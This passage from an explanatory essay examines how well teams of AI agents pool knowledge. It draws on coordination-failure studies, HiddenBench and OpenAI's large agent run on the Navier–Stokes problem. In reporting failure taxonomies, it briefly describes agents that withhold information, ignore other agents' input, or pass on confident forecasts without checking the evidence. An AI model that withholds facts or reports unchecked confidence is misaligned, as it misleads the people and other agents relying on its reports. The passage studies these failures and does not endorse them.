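| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

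Averaged across all six tasks, teams did about as well as a single agent (−0.3%), but they did much better on some tasks and much worse on others. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third studies operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and finished. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which everyone could already see, and spent much of its budget discussing this.

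Whether a job splits into independent parts seems to be a better guide to whether extra agents will help than a single agent's success rate. Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents tend to do harm once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but their own results fit this only loosely. Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on office work, where one agent scored 63%, and centralised teams did much worse on command-line work, where one agent scored 34%.

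From the same experiments, Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These numbers estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues studied why teams of AI agents fail. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they annotated more than 1,600 records of runs from seven multi-agent systems and identified 14 kinds of failure. They grouped these into faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. They also argued that better models alone would not solve the problem, because even an organisation of very capable people can fail if it is badly structured.

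*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same categories, attributes 32.3% of failures to misalignment between agents. The largest part, 13.2%, consists of agents acting inconsistently with their own reasoning, which isn't a communication failure. Agents failed to ask for clarification in 6.8% of cases, ignored another agent's input in 1.9% and withheld information in 0.8%. None of the 14 categories is a difference in concepts, though some of the failures to ask for clarification may have hidden such a difference.

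Withholding is therefore rare in these records but the main cause of failure in HiddenBench. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that Cemri and colleagues studied teams with a common workspace. Their agents had few private facts to withhold, which probably explains the difference. Agents with private records also have other problems, such as never discovering that another agent has a useful ability. If a company's hospital and warehouse instances can't see each other's files, their failures will probably be more like those in HiddenBench.

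Communication can also make a team worse by spreading unsupported confidence. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that criticised one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. In another team, each agent passed its work to the next, and the last ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

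### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is the best-documented success of a very large team of AI agents. The question was whether a smoothly moving fluid, as the equations describe it, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents.

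Agents could send messages only within their own group. OpenAI had some groups try to prove that such a breakdown is impossible and others try to prove the opposite, and it encouraged them to explore varied approaches. Later, OpenAI used Codex, its programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts for the others. The winning group received some of these prompts. OpenAI also gave its agents the solution to a related problem about fluids without friction, which a team of nearly 100 agents had solved in about 50 hours.

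The agents were far from sharing knowledge instantly. Work on Navier–Stokes produced 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Most of the output was therefore probably the agents' own reasoning and calculation, which the others never saw. No agent could have read all the messages either, since even at 100 tokens each they would total 270 million tokens. The team needed a way to choose what to pass on, and OpenAI's researchers and Codex made that choice between groups.

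Passing text had a practical advantage over passing internal states, because OpenAI changed the agents' weights during the run. A model can still read a written result after its weights change, but it would normally have to recompute a cache made with the old weights.

Computer-checked proofs seem to have played a limited part in the team's communication. According to OpenAI, the agents reached their solution before another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The agents could run code, so they may also have checked intermediate results, but OpenAI doesn't describe this. The Lean proof clearly made the final result reliable for everyone else. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people then have to check only that the formal statement means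 the same as the original question.

A checked proof is an unusually good message because the receiver doesn't have to trust the sender or share its way of thinking, so even rivals could exchange one safely. But a proof can be correct without teaching the reader much. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a computer-checked proof about the equations for frictionless fluids by August 22, and Buckmaster called the first AI-written version "the most horrendous I have ever read".

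The check also has to be sound, because a library that every agent trusts spreads mistakes as quickly as discoveries. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents in which a flaw in the checker let invalid results spread through a shared library within 27 minutes, while 62% of the agents remained unaware of the problem.

The Navier–Stokes run had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much the sharing contributed. A single agent with the same 130 billion tokens would have taken far longer, but 10,000 agents that never communicated might also have found a proof. OpenAI had also assigned its agents to the other open Millennium Prize problems and moved them to Navier–Stokes once that problem looked the most promising. The run shows that thousands of copies can cooperate through text well enough to solve an extremely hard problem, at least when a few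 good ideas can redirect the whole team and someone can check the answer.

### What stronger models might change

The results conflict on whether more capable models pool knowledge better. Sun and colleagues found that the disadvantage of working in pairs shrank steadily as models improved. Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its ability to reason on its own reliably predicted how well a group would do, and versions of GPT-5 did no better than much smaller models. A difference in the instructions may explain part of the conflict. Sun and colleagues told their agents that each had half of the problem, so a good reasoner knew there was something to ask for. The agents in HiddenBench didn't know that others might have different information. But when Li and colleagues warned GPT-4.1 agents of this, accuracy rose only to 37%, so the difference in instructions can't be the whole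 explanation.

Kim and colleagues report that the same kinds of team did relatively well when they tried newer models. But the best-known models in all these tests, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old, and OpenAI describes the model behind its Navier–Stokes team as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Many of the failures are also habits, such as not mentioning a fact or not asking a question, and simple rules already correct much of this. Developers could presumably train models to follow such rules without reminders. Low scores on HiddenBench are therefore weak evidence that superintelligent systems would pool knowledge badly.

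Some of the difficulty would remain however intelligent the agents were. Two agents that report only a 50% chance that the connectors match have left out the information needed to find the answer, and the receiver can't recover it by reasoning from those reports. An agent that doesn't know what another needs must send everything or wait for a question. Superintelligent copies would face both problems whenever they had seen different things, unless it was practical to send each other all their evidence.

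Today's teams are equally poor evidence about which channel more capable systems would choose. Developers use text partly because it works with any model without changing its weights, and because people can read it. A team of identical copies that could easily exchange internal states might write much less. The success in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects. Lean can check a proof, but no comparable program can check the warehouse instance's judgement that a supplier is about to fail. The hospital instance would have to trust that judgement or examine the evidence itself.

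Falling computing costs might make efficient sharing less important. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents produced across all the problems they attempted would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. If prices also fell fourfold a year, the same effort would cost about $15,000 after five years. A company could then let thousands of instances rediscover the same thing and have them share only the few results worth explaining.
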